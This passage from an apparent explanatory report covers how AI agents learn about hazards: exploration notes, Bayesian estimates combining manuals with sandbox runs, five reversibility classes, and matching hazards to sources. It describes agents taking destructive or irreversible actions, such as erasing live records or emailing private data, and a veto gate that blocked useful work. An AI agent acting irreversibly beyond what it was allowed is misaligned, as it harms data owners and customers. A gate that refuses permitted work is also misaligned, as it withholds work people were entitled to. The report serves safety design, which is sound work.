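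Whether exploration helped depended on its quality. Claude Opus 4.5 found about 90% of the items, and its notes raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 8.6 points on average. When Qwen3-4B explored for itself, it found 28.5% of the items, and its notes lowered its success rate by 2.2 points. Ordinary training on task rewards reduced the share it found to 18.8%. Training that also rewarded exploration, with one exploratory run for every five ordinary ones, raised its success rate from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it explored before acting.

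The tasks were household chores, science puzzles and crafting games, and the researchers measured success, not safety. But the method would be easy to adapt. A developer could plant dangers in a sandbox, use them as the list of things to discover, and reward the agent for finding and reporting them.

The note itself should also be tested. *SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a readable guide by comparing successful runs with failed ones, then measures the guide's net effect on performance before accepting it. The same test for a hazard note would count both the accidents it prevents and the safe work it makes the agent refuse. Short notes are probably better. In SkillsBench, guides of short or standard length raised success by about 20 points, while the longest ones, which covered only five tasks, raised it by 0.7.

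Gallego's EPO-Safe automates the testing and writing steps when a warning signal is available. Liang and colleagues found that agents tend to write notes that cover too much, so a person is still useful at the end. None of these studies tried all five steps on hazards, so the case for the full procedure rests on evidence for its parts.

### Putting a number on the risk

Bayesian statistics can combine a rate of harm from a manual with a count of harmful runs from a sandbox. Suppose the toolmaker's records suggest that a shortcut destroys live data in 1% of uses. The agent can express this as a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which gives the documentation the same weight as 100 earlier runs, one of them harmful. The mean of a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution is $a/(a+b)$, here 1%.

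If the agent then makes $n$ sandbox runs, $k$ of them harmful, and each counts as a fraction $w$ of a real run, the new estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a + wk}{a + b + wn}$$

Suppose that all 200 sandbox runs are clean, that destroying the data would cost $200,000, and that the shortcut saves $800 of work:

| Evidence | Estimated risk | Average loss | Saving minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation alone | 1% | $2,000 | −$1,200 |
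| With 200 clean runs at full weight | 0.33% | $667 | +$133 |
| With 200 clean runs at half weight | 0.5% | $1,000 | −$200 |

The agent should take the shortcut if each sandbox run counts as much as a real one, but not if the sandbox is imperfect and each run counts only half. The break-even risk is $800/200{,}000$, or 0.4%. After 200 clean runs, the estimated risk falls to that level only if each run counts for at least 0.75 of a real one. At half weight, the agent would need 300 clean runs. The decision therefore depends on $w$, the weight of each sandbox run, which no manual contains and most developers would have to guess.

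The strength of the evidence behind the documentation also matters. Beta(0.1, 9.9) and Beta(10, 990) both have a mean of 1%, but the first gives the manual's figure as much weight as 10 observed uses, and the second as much as 1,000. After 200 clean runs at full weight, the estimate is 0.05% with the first and 0.83% with the second. A manual that lists a risk of "about 1%" should therefore include the number of uses behind that figure.

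Counting each run as half also assumes that the sandbox shows a weaker version of the real danger. Often the worry is that it doesn't show the danger at all, for instance because none of its settings files points to a live database. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the sandbox is blind in this way. If the sandbox can show the harm, the chance of 200 clean runs is $99/299$, or about 33%. If it is blind, the chance is 100%. The clean record therefore raises the probability of blindness:

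$$P(\text{blind} \mid \text{200 clean runs}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.33} \approx 75\%$$

The estimated risk is then $0.75 \times 1\% + 0.25 \times 0.33\%$, or about 0.83%, well above the break-even point. After 1,000 clean runs the estimate would be back up to 0.92%, because a sandbox that never produces a documented danger probably can't produce it. Planting the danger once and checking whether the harm appears would be more informative than all of those runs.

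Even in the most favourable row of the table, there is about a 5% chance that the true risk is above 1%. A company that could absorb a $200,000 loss may reasonably decide by the average, but a company that would be ruined by it should want a wider margin.

### Classes of reversibility

The size of the loss depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. The examples here are for the migrating agent:

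| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act | Read the connection's address |
| R1, restorable | Put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Create a table that someone can drop later |
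| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Change who has access to the database |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Email customer records to an outsider |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever the agent works for can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets the first condition but not necessarily the other two. Resetting a live database could fall anywhere from R1 to R4, depending on the backups, the permissions and what customers have seen.

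Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show why a company should test an undo command before relying on it. In one, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo step dropped the table. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, but the colleague's row was gone. Restoring a saved copy of a file likewise erased every later edit. A sandbox is a good place to discover this if it includes someone else's work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always roll back an agent's context, but only some of its effects on the environment.

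People find the classes hard to apply. In Waghmare and Sufi's register of 536 tools, 21.5% are in R4. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the register for 75 and were higher for 67. The AI overlooked one tool's option for writing to a file, so it suggested rating that tool harmless. The last step of the combined procedure can fail in the same way if the person approves notes without reading them closely.

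Irreversible actions seem to be much rarer in use than in lists of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible, and that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way. Claude made these judgements, often without knowing whether a call was part of a test. Still, at that rate many companies could realistically ask a person about each irreversible action, though not about every action.

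Refusing everything irreversible would be a mistake. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that uses hand-written relations to look for a way to undo each proposed change. It scores a sequence of undo steps by its weakest step and vetoes the call if the score is too low. On τ²-bench, the gate improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and company. The strongest model's score on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These results suggest that the gate got in the way of useful work, though they don't measure any harm it prevented. The class of an action is a better guide to how much evidence and approval an agent needs than to whether it should ever act.

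### Which source for which hazard

How early an agent must know about a hazard depends mainly on whether the damage can be undone. If someone can restore the earlier state, the agent can learn from a mistake on the real system with little harm. Otherwise, it must learn about the hazard before its first real attempt, either from documentation or from a sandbox that reproduces the danger.

Sandbox trials reveal more about common hazards than rare ones. If a hazard appears in one run out of 20, an agent will find it in an afternoon and can measure how often it occurs more accurately than any manual is likely to state. For very rare hazards, the toolmaker's records are a better source.

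Some hazards are easier to see in a sandbox than others. Deleted rows are easy to see, and lost replies become visible if an engineer deliberately drops some. But sending a private email to the wrong person harms people, and because a sandbox has no people in it, that harm doesn't occur there. A builder can add a signal that marks the action as dangerous, but could usually write the rule down just as easily.

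Both sources can go out of date. When a tool changes with every release, its manual soon falls behind, while a program can repeat a sandbox test overnight. When a company changes a rule, such as who must approve a reset, editing the document is quicker than retraining the agent. Some facts, such as which server is live, change too fast for either source, so the agent has to check them.

For typical hazards in the migrating agent's work, the four properties point to these sources:

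| Hazard | Can anyone undo it? | How often it arises | Does a sandbox show it? | How fast it changes | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A migration step breaks the test copy's tables | Yes | Often | Yes | With each release | Trial, repeated after updates |
| A retry after a lost reply charges a customer twice | Mostly, by refund | Occasionally | Only if someone drops replies | Slowly | Documentation for the remedy, trial for whether the server supports it |
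| A planning command erases live records | Only with a good backup | Rarely | Only with a decoy database | With each release | Documentation first, then a targeted trial |
| An email reveals private records | No | Rarely | No, without an added signal | Slowly | Documentation, with approval before sending |
| A server switches from test to live | Depends on what the agent does next | Unpredictably | No | At any time | A check of the current state |

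The entries are judgements, and another company might fill in some of them differently. A company with hourly backups and nobody else editing its database could let an agent learn from real mistakes that would ruin a company without backups.

The hardest case is a hazard that is irreversible, rare, undocumented and invisible in the sandbox. Deleting old backups could be one. Neither documentation nor sandbox trials would warn the agent in time, so the company has to limit the damage in advance, for example by keeping a copy of the backups that the agent's credentials can't reach.
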